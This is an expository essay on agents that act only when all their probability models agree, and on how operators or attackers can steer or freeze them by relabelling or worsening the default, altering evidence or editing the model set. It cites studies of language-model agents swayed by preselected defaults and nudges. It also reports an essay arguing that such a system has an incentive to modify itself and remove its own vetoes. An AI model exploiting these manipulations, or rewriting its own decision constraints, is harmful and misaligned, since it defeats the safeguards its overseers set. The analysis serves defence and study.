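# How agents that act only when all their models agree can be steered or frozen

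## How an agent that requires unanimity decides

In expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, an agent forms one probability distribution over what might happen, assigns a value to each outcome, and takes the option with the highest average value. This works badly when nothing justifies a single distribution. For example, when flood records are short and the climate is shifting, two competent hydrologists may give different flood probabilities. One family of proposals uses a unanimity-gated agent, which keeps every distribution it cannot rule out and leaves its present course only when the change is an improvement under all of them.

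The rule is cautious. Under fixed conditions, nobody can make an agent that follows it lose through trades, which is not true of many other rules for handling several models. But the agent's behaviour depends on what counts as its present course and on whether its models agree, and other people can often change both.

### Bewley's theory

The unanimity rule comes from economics. In *Knightian Decision Theory*, Truman Bewley (1986) wanted to make rigorous Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where the agent knows the odds, and uncertainty, where it does not. He dropped completeness from the usual axioms of rational choice. Completeness requires that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. In the resulting theory, as Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2018) describe it in *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction*, the agent has one utility function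 and a set of probability distributions, which are its models. It strictly prefers one option to another exactly when that option has higher expected utility under every model. No model carries more weight than another. With a single model, the theory reduces to expected utility, and the larger the set grows, the fewer pairs of options the agent can rank.

Two options are incomparable when one is better under some models and the other is better under others. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent agent would switch for a penny. Suppose the chance of a flood ranges from 0.3 to 0.6 across the models, and a ticket pays 10 if the flood comes. The ticket's expected value then ranges from 3 to 6. An agent without the ticket will buy it for anything under 3, an agent that already holds it will sell for anything over 6, and at prices in between neither agent trades.

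An agent with incomplete preferences still has to do something when it cannot rank its options. Bewley addressed this with an inertia assumption, under which the agent keeps the status quo unless it prefers an alternative. *Knightian Uncertainty and Expected Utility Theory* (2000), from the Reserve Bank of Australia, points out that without some such assumption the agent could make a series of decisions that contradict each other. Mandler (2009), in *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade*, explained that an agent can end up with an inferior outcome by swapping options on which it has no judgment, but never by swapping options between which it is indifferent.

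The status quo is the default here, meaning the option that stands if the agent approves nothing. (Researchers who penalise AI systems for their side effects call it the baseline.) Write $u$ for the utility function, $P$ for the model set and $d$ for the default. An option $f$ replaces $d$ only if

$$E_p[u(f)] > E_p[u(d)] \quad \text{for every } p \in P.$$

Echenique, Miyashita and colleagues (2022), in *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning*, state the rule in this form and draw the consequence that when $f$ and $d$ are incomparable, the default stays. A single number carries the same information. The margin of $f$ over $d$ is

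$$m(f,d) = \min_{p \in P}\left\{E_p[u(f)] - E_p[u(d)]\right\},$$

the gain in expected value according to the model least favourable to $f$. The agent moves if the margin is positive. Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, write Bewley's preference as such a minimum, with the small difference that they let a margin of exactly zero count as a weak preference. They also note that the preference is transitive: if $f$ beats $g$ and $g$ beats $h$, then $f$ beats $h$.

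### An example with three offers

Suppose an agent manages a reservoir, and its models assign a flood probabilities between 0.3 and 0.6. We write the utility of each option as (flood, no flood). The default is to keep the current release schedule, worth (0, 0). Option A is to draw the water down early, worth (10, -2). Option B is to fill the reservoir and sell the water, worth (-4, 8). Option C is to rent emergency pumps, worth (4, -4).

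An option's expected value changes linearly with the flood probability, so the least favourable model is always at one end of the range, and calculating the expected value at both ends is enough to find it. For A at a flood probability of 0.3, the expected value is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (-2) = 1.6.

| Option | Payoffs | Value at 0.3 | Value at 0.6 | Margin over default | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
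| A | (10, -2) | 1.6 | 5.2 | 1.6 | passes |
| B | (-4, 8) | 4.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | passes |
| C | (4, -4) | -1.6 | 0.8 | -1.6 | refused |

A and B are each better than the default under every model, but neither is better than the other under every model. A is better than B when the chance of a flood exceeds 5/12, or about 0.42, and the chance is above that threshold in some models and below it in others. An agent that holds either option therefore refuses to switch to the other.

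C fails because its range of possible gains, from -1.6 to 0.8, includes zero. In statistics, *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) derives a similar rule for deciding whom to treat when hidden factors leave only a range for a treatment's effect. The rule departs from an existing policy only where the whole range lies on one side of zero. Where the range includes zero, the rule repeats the existing policy, so whoever set that default determines the decision whenever the models disagree.

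### Rules that look similar

Several other rules also work with a set of models, and they come apart from Bewley's in ways that matter for manipulation.

One is a permissive rule, under which the agent accepts a swap if at least one model favours it. Nakamura and Yanagita discuss preferences of this type, which are complete but not transitive. Such an agent takes C, because C gains 0.8 if the flood probability is 0.6. It can also be exploited. Suppose it holds A+, a slightly improved version of A that pays (10.5, -1.5). If it is offered B in exchange, it accepts because the 0.3 model favours the swap. If it is then offered ordinary A for B, it accepts because the 0.6 model favours that swap. It has now lost half a unit, whether or not there is a flood. This is a money pump, which *Money-Pump Arguments* defines as a situation in which an agent ends up paying for something it could have kept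 for free, while knowing in advance what choices it would face. The unanimity-gated agent refuses the first swap and keeps A+.

Another rule, maxmin, compares options by their worst-case expected values. Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, compare Bewley's rule to a board of experts who each have a veto, and maxmin to the precautionary principle a government might fall back on when the board disagrees. Maxmin ranks all options and needs no default. Starting from (0, 0), it accepts the same options as the unanimity rule, since the default is worth zero under every model. Starting from B, it trades B for A because A's worst case is 1.6 and B's is 0.8. The unanimity rule refuses this trade because it loses 2.8 under the 0.3 model.

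Echenique and colleagues propose a stricter test, where the worst case of the new option must beat the best case of the old one. Starting from (0, 0), the verdicts are again the same. But an agent that holds A would refuse A+, even though A+ is worth more in every case, because A+ is worth 2.1 at worst and A is worth 5.2 at best. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, object to a similar test in machine learning because it evaluates the two policies under different models, and when the uncertainty is large, even the existing policy can fail the test against itself. Bewley's rule uses the same model for both options in each comparison.

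### Two gates

The table shows which options may replace the default, but not what the agent does when both A and B are available. Designers can handle that case in two ways.

The default gate permits any option that every model prefers to the default. A and B both qualify, so the agent needs another rule to choose between them. Ortoleva (2008), in *Status Quo Bias, Multiple Priors and Uncertainty Aversion*, derives a two-step procedure from axioms about how people treat a status quo. An agent leaves its status quo only for something better under all its probability distributions, then ranks the options that qualify by a second criterion, which in one version is a single distribution from inside the set. The choice between A and B depends on this criterion. If the single distribution gives a flood probability of 0.45, the agent selects A (3.4 against 2.6), and if it gives 0.4, the agent selects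 B (3.2 against 2.8). A rule that picks the largest margin selects A.

The best-option gate is stricter. It permits an option only if every model prefers it to everything else on the menu:

$$E_p[u(f)] > E_p[u(g)] \quad \text{for every } p \in P \text{ and every other option } g.$$

Apart from ties, this is what Lopomo and colleagues call an optimal choice. A maximal choice, in their terms, only requires that the agent prefers no other option to it. Every finite menu contains a maximal option, but it may not contain an optimal one. Here A and B are both maximal and neither is optimal, so an agent using the best-option gate stays with the default, even though every model ranks both offers above the default. If B were not available, A would pass, with a margin of 1.6 over the default and 3.2 over C.

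An agent freezes when it stays with the default because its models disagree. Under the default gate, an offer freezes the agent only when the models disagree about whether it beats the default. Under the best-option gate, the agent also freezes when the models disagree about which of two good offers is better.

The case for the second gate, the best-option gate, is that the default gate leaves the final choice to a tie-break, and a tie-break based on one distribution brings back the unsupported judgment that the model set was meant to avoid. With the best-option gate, the agent never takes an action that any model in the set ranks below another available action. The drawback is that the agent sometimes does nothing even when every model agrees that doing nothing is the worst of the serious options.

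### Why designers want a gate

Current AI agents mostly err in the other direction, acting when they should hold back or ask. *AgentAbstain* (2026) studies whether language-model agents know when not to act. In its close reading of 25 cases, the main failure was action bias, in which agents carried out some interpretation of an instruction instead of questioning whether the instruction made sense. The sample is small, and the study presents this pattern as a hypothesis. *DelegationBench* (2026) compares models with annotators on when an agent should ask before acting. Several GPT-family models went ahead in more than half of the scenarios where the annotators would have intervened.

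A more theoretical worry is that an agent optimising in a novel situation may be optimising for the wrong model of the world, or for a reward signal that no longer tracks what its designers wanted. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes this problem and addresses it by having the agent defer to mentors. This is not a unanimity rule, but the motive is the same. Disagreement among an agent's models can be an internal sign that one of them is wrong, which an agent with a single model lacks.

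Petrik and colleagues built the machine-learning version of the default gate. Their method starts from a baseline policy, such as the one a company already uses, and a set of models consistent with the data. It searches for the policy with the largest margin, meaning the gain over the baseline that holds under every model. The baseline has a margin of zero, so the method never returns a policy with a negative margin. They also prove that the best policy may have to randomise. In the reservoir example, tossing a fair coin between A and B yields an average of 3 whether or not the flood comes, so the coin toss has a margin of 3, compared with 1.6 for A alone.

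*SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) applies a related rule to language-model agents that act on stored memories. The system lists the states of the world that remain plausible, such as one in which a folder marked for deletion has since become shared, and allows an action only if it is safe in all of them. It therefore also requires unanimity, but about safety rather than gain over a default. In the paper's simulator, an agent that acted on the single most plausible state did something unsafe in 41.2% of episodes. The rule cut this to 2.5%, but the agent fell back to doing nothing in 52.8% of episodes and completed only 44.7% of tasks. When the agent could make up to two quick checks before deciding, such as reading a file's ownership, it completed 97.4% of tasks with an unsafe rate of 2.6%.

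These episodes are simulated, with three to six candidate states each and checks that always return the truth, so the exact figures probably will not carry over to real deployments, though the general trade-off between safety and action probably will. On its own, a unanimity requirement makes an agent safer largely by stopping it from acting. It becomes useful when the agent can gather evidence that resolves the disagreement between its models, so the agent relies heavily on that evidence.

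### What the rule guarantees

Suppose the agent starts at $x_0$ and accepts a series of offers $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n$, with each accepted offer becoming the default for the next decision. This is an inherited default, one that the agent's own previous choice has set. Every step raises expected utility under every model, so for every $p$ in the set

$$E_p[u(x_n)] > E_p[u(x_{n-1})] > \dots > E_p[u(x_0)].$$

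If the agent accepts a series of offers, no model ranks the final outcome below the starting point. The margin of the whole path is at least the sum of the margins of its steps. Moving from the default to A gains at least 1.6 and moving from A to A+ gains 0.5, so A+ is at least 2.1 better than the default. Mandler (2025), in *The Rationality of Choice*, bases a general defence of incomplete preferences on this kind of protection. He argues that agents can protect themselves from harm by keeping the status quo unless they are offered an unambiguously better option. On this view, the gap between buying and selling prices, which behavioural economists consider an anomaly, results from rational choice.

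If the agent instead measures every offer against the original default, the guarantee still holds for the starting point but no longer protects later gains. A, A+ and B all beat (0, 0), so the agent could swap A+ for B and then B for A, which leaves it better off than at the start but worse off than it was with A+.

The proof assumes that nobody outside the sequence of accepted offers changes the default, and that the agent's values and model set stay the same. Each of these conditions is easy to break. Suppose the agent has drawn the reservoir down (option A), and a new forecast then moves the flood probability to between 0.05 and 0.1. A is now worth between -1.4 and -0.8, and every model ranks it below the schedule the agent gave up. This happens without anyone cheating or the agent being incoherent. Bastianello and colleagues recount the result that Bewley's rule stays dynamically consistent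 if the agent updates each model separately by Bayes' rule, meaning that its choices after learning something agree with the plan it would have made beforehand. But the proof's guarantee compares the start and end of the sequence using one fixed set of beliefs, and the forecast changed the agent's beliefs.

The guarantee also applies only to the models in the set, so it is weaker than a guarantee about the world. Petrik and colleagues can call their policies safe only because they assume that the true model is in the set. When Akewar and Ranjan left the true state off the list in about 10% of episodes, unsafe actions rose from 2.6% to 10.1%, because the remaining states could all agree on a wrong action.

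Finally, the rule does not account for gains the agent passes up. An agent that refuses B while holding A may miss an improvement it could have reached only through B.

### What someone can change, and who might do it

Four inputs are open to tampering: the default, the menu of offers, the evidence and the models. (Someone could also alter the agent's values, but that would redirect any agent, gated or not.)

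Changing the default changes what every offer has to beat, and labelling a different option as the default can be enough. Changing the evidence moves the models closer together or further apart. Even true evidence can move them apart through dilation, in which the range of probabilities for an event widens whichever result the agent learns. Changing the model set directly is cruder but very effective, because each added model adds a veto and each deleted model removes one.

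The guarantee holds for any series of offers, including the menu, so someone who controls only the offers cannot push the agent below its starting point. They can still decide which improvement the agent gets or, under the best-option gate, whether it gets one at all.

An outsider, such as a trading partner or a data supplier, will usually have access to the menu and the evidence. The operator, who deploys the agent, routinely sets the default, the menu or the models, so tampering by the operator can look just like configuration.

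The agent itself may also have a reason to remove the unanimity requirement. *Why Not Subagents?*, an online essay that retracts its lead author's earlier defence of incomplete preferences, describes two people who share a pizza and can each veto a change of topping. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But one vetoes the move from mushroom to anchovy and the other vetoes the move from anchovy to pepperoni, so if the offers come in that order they stay with mushroom. Both would do better, on average, if they signed a suitably randomised contract in advance that gave up some of the vetoes. The essay concludes that a system with such preferences has an incentive to modify itself until they are complete, which would remove the unanimity requirement. It is unclear how far this applies to Bewley's agent, because its models differ in their beliefs, while the pizza eaters differ in their tastes and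 share their beliefs about which offers will come. The essay concedes that with different beliefs there may be no contract that both find attractive.

Tampering can steer the agent or freeze it. Steering means that the agent moves, but someone else has determined where. Freezing means that the agent stays put because its models disagree. An operator may freeze an agent to stop it from doing something dangerous. An attacker may use the same means for a denial of service, an attack that causes harm by stopping a system from working. For example, if the flood is coming, a reservoir agent stuck on its old schedule forgoes the 10 units that option A would have brought.

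## Naming a different option as the default

The reservoir agent refuses option C, the rental pumps, when someone offers it. A person who wants the pumps rented can still get them by making C the default, so that the pumps arrive unless the agent cancels them. The agent will not cancel, because its models disagree about cancelling just as they disagreed about renting. Going back to the old schedule would gain 1.6 if the flood probability is 0.3 and lose 0.8 if it is 0.6. The agent's beliefs, its values and the payoffs are the same in both cases, and the only difference is which option needs the agent's approval.

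### How much depends on the label

The same thing happens with every incomparable pair. If the offer $f$ were the default and $d$ the offer, the agent would look at the margin of $d$ over $f$, which is

$$m(d,f) = -\max_{p \in P}\left\{E_p[u(f)] - E_p[u(d)]\right\}.$$

When some models favour $f$ and others favour $d$, both $m(f,d)$ and $m(d,f)$ are negative, and the agent keeps whichever option it starts with. An agent with a single model has $m(d,f) = -m(f,d)$, so unless the options tie, it ends up with the same option whichever one it starts with.

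Relabelling can work however large the stakes are. If the pump contract were ten times bigger, worth (40, -40), the agent would still keep it as a default, although one model expects a loss of 16. The only limit is that the agent leaves a default when every model favours the move, as it would leave (-1, -1) for (0, 0). To hold the agent in place under the default gate, the named default therefore has to match or beat each offer under at least one model. Someone who can also worsen the default has further options. It is still guaranteed that no model ranks the end below the start, but that doesn't protect the agent here, because the relabeller chose the start.

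With all four options on the menu, the label matters in a different way under each gate:

| Named default | Passes the default gate | Result, default gate | Result, best-option gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | A and B | A or B, by tie-break | (0, 0) |
| A | nothing | A | A |
| B | nothing | B | B |
| C | A | A | C |

B narrowly fails to beat C because the two are worth the same at a flood probability of 0.6. Under the default gate, whoever names the default can choose between A and B, bypassing the tie-break, but cannot make the agent keep C while A is available. Under the best-option gate, the agent keeps whatever default it is given, even C, which every model ranks below A. The best-option gate therefore gives whoever names the default more power, despite looking more cautious, at least on menus where no option beats all the others.

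### Ways to relabel

Relabelling is often easy because "the default" can refer to several things. Researchers who penalise AI systems for side effects encountered this problem early. Their methods don't require unanimity, but they subtract a penalty for departing from a baseline, which the researchers have to define. *Low impact agency* (2023) lists three candidates: the world as it was when the agent started, the world in which the agent never acted, and the world in which it does nothing from now on.

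The default can be ambiguous when a process is already running. Suppose the pumps are in place on a weekly contract that lapses on Friday. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) notes that "status quo" can mean either the current value of some quantity or whatever follows if nobody intervenes. On the first reading, having pumps is the default, so the agent renews the contract; on the second, it lets the contract lapse. A change can also preserve some features of a process while altering others. *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (Nebel, 2015) gives the example of a Coca-Cola drinker whose preference may depend more on the brand than the taste. Likewise, an operator who replaces a service but keeps its name can present the replacement as the current state.

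Inaction can also be defined in different ways. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) explain in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that an inactive agent is usually modeled as repeating a null action that does nothing. This is harmless for a cleaning robot, but a car on a highway whose controller does nothing will probably crash. For such a system, someone has to write a safe policy and count it as inaction. At the reservoir, "no command" could mean that the gates hold their last position, close, or return to manual control, and each is a different default. Lindner and colleagues also distinguish between an agent that is present but idle and one that was never deployed, since an agent's mere presence can have effects. For example, staff who would have worked the gates by hand may have gone home because the agent is in place.

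The default also depends on the reference date. If the default is the state of the world at deployment, an agent deployed on Monday, before the pumps come, has (0, 0) as its default, and an agent deployed on Tuesday has C. Restarting the agent could change the date. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) describes a baseline that is updated at every step to what would have happened if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. With that definition, the agent's earlier choices help determine its default.

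Finally, an operator can turn an act into an omission by queueing the pump order and asking the agent whether to stop it. This changes what happens if the agent approves nothing. Other relabelling changes only the description that the gate uses, which can be worse. Suppose the gate compares offers with C, but no pumps will come if the agent approves nothing. A supplier now offers slightly cheaper pumps, worth (4, -3). Every model ranks these above C, so the agent accepts. Under the 0.3 model, it is 0.9 worse off than if it had approved nothing. The guarantee itself fails because the gate compares offers with a starting point the agent was never at.

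### Whether deferring to a default is a mistake

People defer to defaults too. Bostrom and Ord recount a survey in which two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with more reliable service than the other, chose among six combinations of reliability and price. Of those with the more reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it and 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. Of those with the less reliable service, 58.3% chose to keep it and 5.8% chose the other group's service.

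Bostrom and Ord regard much of this as error and propose the reversal test as a check. They would ask someone who thinks increasing a quantity would be bad whether decreasing it would be good. If the person rejects both changes, they should explain why the present value is better than those on either side. Few values are local optima, so without an explanation there is reason to suspect bias. Some objections pass the test. For example, making everyone four inches taller would bring little benefit and require redesigning clothes and buildings, so it is reasonable to oppose a change in either direction.

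The reservoir agent does badly on this test. The opposite of renting pumps is hiring out the reservoir's own, worth (-4, 4). The expected value of doing so runs from 1.6 at a flood probability of 0.3 to -0.8 at 0.6, so the agent refuses this as well as C. But C is an improvement when the flood probability is above 0.5, and hiring pumps out is an improvement when it is below 0.5, so the agent passes up an improvement under every model except one that puts the probability at exactly 0.5.

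The agent can explain why it keeps the present number of pumps, though Bostrom and Ord would not accept the explanation. It cannot tell whether more or fewer would be better, and it does not assume that the present number is optimal. Bostrom and Ord answer a similar argument from risk by saying that uncertainty favours the status quo only if the expected losses from a change exceed the expected gains. That reply requires a single expectation, and Bewley's agent has a range of them. The disagreement is therefore about whether a rational agent must have one probability distribution, which the reversal test cannot settle. The test still reliably detects that the choice depends on which option is named as the default.

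Bostrom and Ord's double reversal test uses both readings of the status quo. In the test, a chemical in the water supply is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and a permanent gene therapy would exactly offset the damage. Most people would want the therapy. Years later the chemical disappears, and intelligence will rise unless someone intervenes, which hardly anyone would do. Bostrom and Ord conclude that there is a strong initial case for the therapy even if there had never been a chemical. The argument depends on a firm verdict at the first step, which a unanimity-gated agent might not give if its models disagree about the value of intelligence. It would offset the damage if its default were the current level, and accept the damage if its default were whatever happens without intervention. In *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, Clarke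 (2016) argues that the original test applies to fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord recognise, and that they overlook one way of meeting its burden of proof.

Nebel argues that some deference to the status quo is fully rational. The argument relies on the philosopher G. A. Cohen's principle that we have reason to preserve existing valuable things even when we could replace them with something equally good or better. For example, having other children would not compensate a parent whose children had died, however good the new family was. If the principle is right, a preference for the status quo can survive the reversal test, because a change in either direction may destroy something worth keeping.

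This gives little support to an option that is merely labelled the default. The principle covers only things of value that really exist, and Nebel does not argue that being the status quo is in itself a reason to prefer an option. The principle would not apply to a pump order that an operator queued this morning, though it might apply to a wetland that depends on the current release schedule. The agent's utility function could also include the loss of the wetland, which would then count whichever option was the default.

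Nebel distinguishes this defence from Mandler's, which rests on the good effects of a policy of keeping the status quo. Of the two, Mandler's fits Bewley's agent, but it gives no reason to choose one default over another, so the agent can still be steered by naming a different option as the default.

A default might also be evidence. Gilboa and Wang (2018), in *Rational Status Quo*, discuss employees who accept the default contribution on a pension form. If the people who designed the form made the most common choice the default, and most employees chose well, then an employee who knows little may do well to accept it. In their model, a person has several theories, one of which, $t_0$, is that the current choice is best. The person sticks with the status quo as long as $t_0$ explains the evidence at least as well as every rival theory $t$:

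$$\prod_c t_0(c)^{I(c)} \geq \prod_c t(c)^{I(c)},$$

where $I(c)$ is the number of cases of type $c$ observed so far and $t(c)$ is the probability that theory $t$ gives to such a case. The account can be refuted. If two separate bodies of evidence each leave someone with the status quo, the two combined should as well. In a looser version, where the person needs a certain amount of evidence before switching, news that makes someone leave the status quo cannot bring them back when more of the same news arrives.

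Gilboa and Wang note that the inference fails if the earlier employees gave the problem little thought or copied their colleagues. It fails worse if whoever set the default wants to mislead. For the reservoir agent, we can separate a label's effect as information from its effect through the gate. Suppose an experienced engineer made C the default, and learning this moves every model's flood probability above 0.5. The agent would then accept C even if it were an offer rather than the default. If learning this moves only some models that far, the agent keeps C only because of the gate, and the engineer's expertise does not justify the result.

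### Tests on language models

Several experiments measure how far defaults sway language models. None of the systems tested requires a set of probability models to agree before it acts, and none reports such a set.

Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, adapted a game that earlier researchers had run with people. The player saw a table of baskets with hidden quantities of several prizes, and could pay to uncover quantities before choosing a basket. In half the games, the player could first accept or decline a default basket. The default always had the most prizes in total, but it wasn't necessarily the most valuable basket because the prizes were worth different amounts.

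People chose that basket with an estimated probability of 0.51 when it was not offered as a default and 0.88 when it was. The probability with the default was 1.0 for GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it rose from 0.33 to 0.99. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were at about 0.9 and did not differ significantly from people. Most of the eight models accepted the default at the start even when another basket was better. People accepted it less often, but they were no better at telling good defaults from bad ones.

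In this game, though, accepting the default was a good strategy. GPT-4o mini earned about 143 points on average without the default and about 180 with it, compared with 184 for optimal play. The default carried useful information, as in Gilboa and Wang's pension example, so a high acceptance rate is weak evidence of irrationality. Accepting bad defaults is more worrying, because a hostile designer would supply them.

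These models are now old, but newer ones behave similarly. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) had 3,600 agents use a browser to shop at a simulated online grocery. The agents ran on six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each agent had to pick one of two products in each of six categories, and in the default condition the site had preselected one of the two. The experimenters varied which product was preselected, so that without any nudge agents would choose it about half the time. Agents that did no explicit reasoning chose the preselected product about 92% of the time, and agents set to reason at length chose it about 86% of the time.

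The average combines very different results. Reasoning cut acceptance of the default from 84% to 48% in Gemini 3.5 Flash, removing the default's effect, but acceptance changed much less in the smaller Gemini model. Reasoning also made agents slightly more likely to follow a label saying that a product had the highest customer satisfaction (98% with reasoning, 96% without). The shopper's instructions expressed no preference between the products, so keeping the preselected one was not clearly a mistake, but it effectively let the site's designer make the choice.

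Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, come closest to testing relabelling directly. Their benchmark has 218 moral dilemmas, each in two versions with opposite defaults. In one dilemma, a driver has badly injured a deer. In the first version, a friend will put the deer down only if the driver says so. In the second, the friend will do it unless the driver objects. Someone who chooses not to act both times lets the deer suffer in the first version and die in the second, which means they chose inaction regardless of what happened to the deer. Lee and colleagues count this pattern as omission bias. Across eight models, the rate ranged from 6.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B, with a mean of 30%. Among five further models, it ranged from 6% to 25%, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 18%.

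Lee and colleagues asked a language model to answer dilemmas as a utilitarian, a Kantian and three other kinds of moral philosopher, then selected those where these personas consistently favoured opposite outcomes. The eight tested models showed omission bias in 30% of the selected dilemmas and in about 12% of a sample of the others. This looks somewhat like a freeze, since inaction is more common where perspectives conflict. But the personas were not part of the tested models, and their disagreement may only indicate that a case is hard.

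An experimenter can use the paired versions as a reversal test, but asking the models to apply the test themselves increased omission bias. When the prompt told them to give a tentative answer, imagine the same case with the default reversed, and then give a final answer, the mean rate of omission bias rose from 30% to 57%, with increases in all eight models. The tentative answer may have caused this, because asking for one and then for the best opposing argument also raised the rate, to 40%. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 14%, and stating a moral principle first lowered it to 21%. In both cases, some of the reduction came from models that now answered yes to both versions, which is the opposite bias.

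These experiments show that relabelling the default steers systems of a kind that people already deploy, and that the new label can come from a web page. They cannot show why, because a model would make the same choices whether it saw no reason to prefer either option, took the default as advice, or paid too little attention. For a unanimity-gated agent, the effect follows from the rule, so no experiment is needed. The results would be relevant to such an agent if its designers used a language model to read the default from a website or a form, because whoever wrote the page could then name the default.

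### Defences

The simplest defence is to fix the default before deployment by specifying its content rather than using a phrase like "the current state". This stops an outsider from naming a different default later, but it doesn't constrain the operator who chooses it. A fixed default also goes out of date. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a test environment for side effects, notes that a baseline fixed at the starting state counts all natural change as a side effect. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* found that penalties based on the starting state lead agents to interfere with changes they did not cause.

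A fixed policy stays suitable for longer than a fixed state, because it can specify what to do as the water rises. Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could write such a policy, but warn that this takes time and is not always feasible. They say that designing a safe baseline for tasks that need continuous control is an open problem.

Another defence is to run the gate under several candidate defaults and accept an option only if it beats all of them under every model. For a list of candidates $D$, the condition is

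$$\min_{d \in D} m(f,d) > 0.$$

If the candidates are (0, 0) and C, option A passes with a margin of 1.6, and the agent can take A without settling which candidate is the real default. This seems to be the most useful check, because it often allows action and takes little computation. However, the list of candidates must be short, and outsiders must not be able to add to it. If someone adds B, A fails, because A and B are incomparable. As the list grows towards the whole menu, the check turns into the best-option gate and causes the same freezes.

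The strictest defence is to act only on verdicts that stay the same whichever option is called the default. With two options, $f$ and $g$, the agent would choose $f$ only if it moves to $f$ when $g$ is the default and stays with $f$ when $f$ is the default. The first condition requires every model to prefer $f$, and the second then follows. These verdicts are therefore exactly the models' unanimous rankings.

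This leaves C against (0, 0) undecided. The agent keeps whichever of the two it starts with, so neither choice stands, but the pumps will either be there on Friday or not. A rule that ignores which option is labelled the default could settle the matter. Under maxmin, the agent chooses (0, 0), because C is worth -1.6 at worst. With a single distribution, it chooses C if the flood probability is above 0.5. But maxmin agrees with every unanimous ranking, so an agent that uses it for all the undecided pairs is a maxmin agent, and one that uses a single distribution for them is an expected-utility agent again. In both cases, one model's disagreement is no longer enough to block a change.

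Evidence could settle the choice without removing the veto. If a forecast moved every model to the same side of 0.5, the agent would make the same choice under either default. Until the forecast arrives, whether the pumps run depends on how someone set up the contract.

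## Making the default worse and attaching costs to good offers

Relabelling doesn't change any outcomes. Someone who can change them, for example by damaging the reservoir's gates, can make the default so bad that the agent accepts an offer it would otherwise refuse, or accepts worse terms on one it already wanted. Political scientists worked out this mechanism in the 1970s while studying how American voters approve school budgets.

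### The agenda-setter model

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, describe an agenda setter, an official who proposes a budget and wants it to be as large as possible. Voters can only approve or reject the proposal. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level that the law fixes in advance, such as last year's budget or zero.

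With a single voter, the result is easy to derive. Let $V(E)$ be the voter's utility from a budget $E$, which rises up to an ideal budget $\hat{E}$ and falls beyond it. Suppose the fallback $q$ is below the ideal. The voter approves any $E$ with $V(E) \geq V(q)$, so the setter proposes the largest such budget, which lies above the ideal, at the point where the voter is indifferent between it and the fallback. Lowering $q$ lowers $V(q)$ and pushes that point further out. If the voter minds a shortfall exactly as much as an excess of the same size, the largest budget that passes is

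$$E^*(q) = 2\hat{E} - q.$$

A voter whose ideal is 900 dollars per student will accept up to 1,100 when the fallback is 700, and up to 1,600 when it is 200. If the fallback is at or above the ideal, the setter cannot get the voter to accept an increase.

The result also holds for many voters. A voter who approves $E$ over the fallback $q$ will still approve it if the fallback drops to $q'$, because $q$ lies between $q'$ and $E$, and a voter with single-peaked preferences always prefers a middle point to at least one of the two ends. This voter doesn't prefer $q$ to $E$, so they must prefer $q$ to $q'$, and therefore $E$ to $q'$. Because this is true of each voter, lowering the fallback never loses a proposal any votes, and the result holds under both unanimity and majority rule.

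Romer and Rosenthal illustrate this with a highway department that asks three voters to pay for replacing a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement the voters will approve. If the old bridge is bad enough, all three voters would prefer a cheaper new bridge to the one they approve, but none of them can propose it.

### Evidence from school budgets

Oregon offered a good test because state law set each school district's fallback by a formula based on its 1916 tax base, so fallbacks varied widely for reasons outside the setter's control. Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, analysed the votes of 111 districts for the 1971–72 school year. They estimated that a fallback below about 211 dollars per student was too low to keep schools open. The average proposal was 957 dollars. Proposals were 14.3% higher in districts just below the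 threshold than in districts just above it, though the standard error implies a range of roughly 4% to 25%.

In some districts, a failed vote did close the schools for several months. But the data fit only part of the model. Above the threshold, a 10% higher fallback was associated with proposals about 2% higher, while the simple model predicts lower ones and a version with uncertain turnout allows either direction. The study is therefore good evidence that setters gain from the prospect of closure, but weak evidence that they gain from every small drop in the fallback.

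Later work found that the effect depends on district size. Stevens and Mason (1996), in *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, concluded that large Oregon districts got more than the median voter wanted by using low fallbacks and implying that schools would close. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley studied 544 New York districts and found that large ones behaved more like budget maximisers, while small ones made proposals closer to what the median voter wanted. In his review *The Setter Model*, Rosenthal (1990) acknowledged that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics.

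### Models as voters with vetoes

We can apply this to a unanimity-gated agent by treating each model as a voter with a veto, whose utility for an option is the option's expected value under that model. The agent's options don't lie on a line from small to large, but Romer and Rosenthal also prove a version of the result that doesn't require this. If a change of fallback makes some voters worse off and none better off, the setter does at least as well as before.

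Vetoes protect voters. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) shows that a setter who can bundle policies with payments, and has enough rounds of proposals, gets its favourite policy under any voting rule that gives nobody a veto. But a veto only lets its holder block outcomes it considers worse than the fallback.

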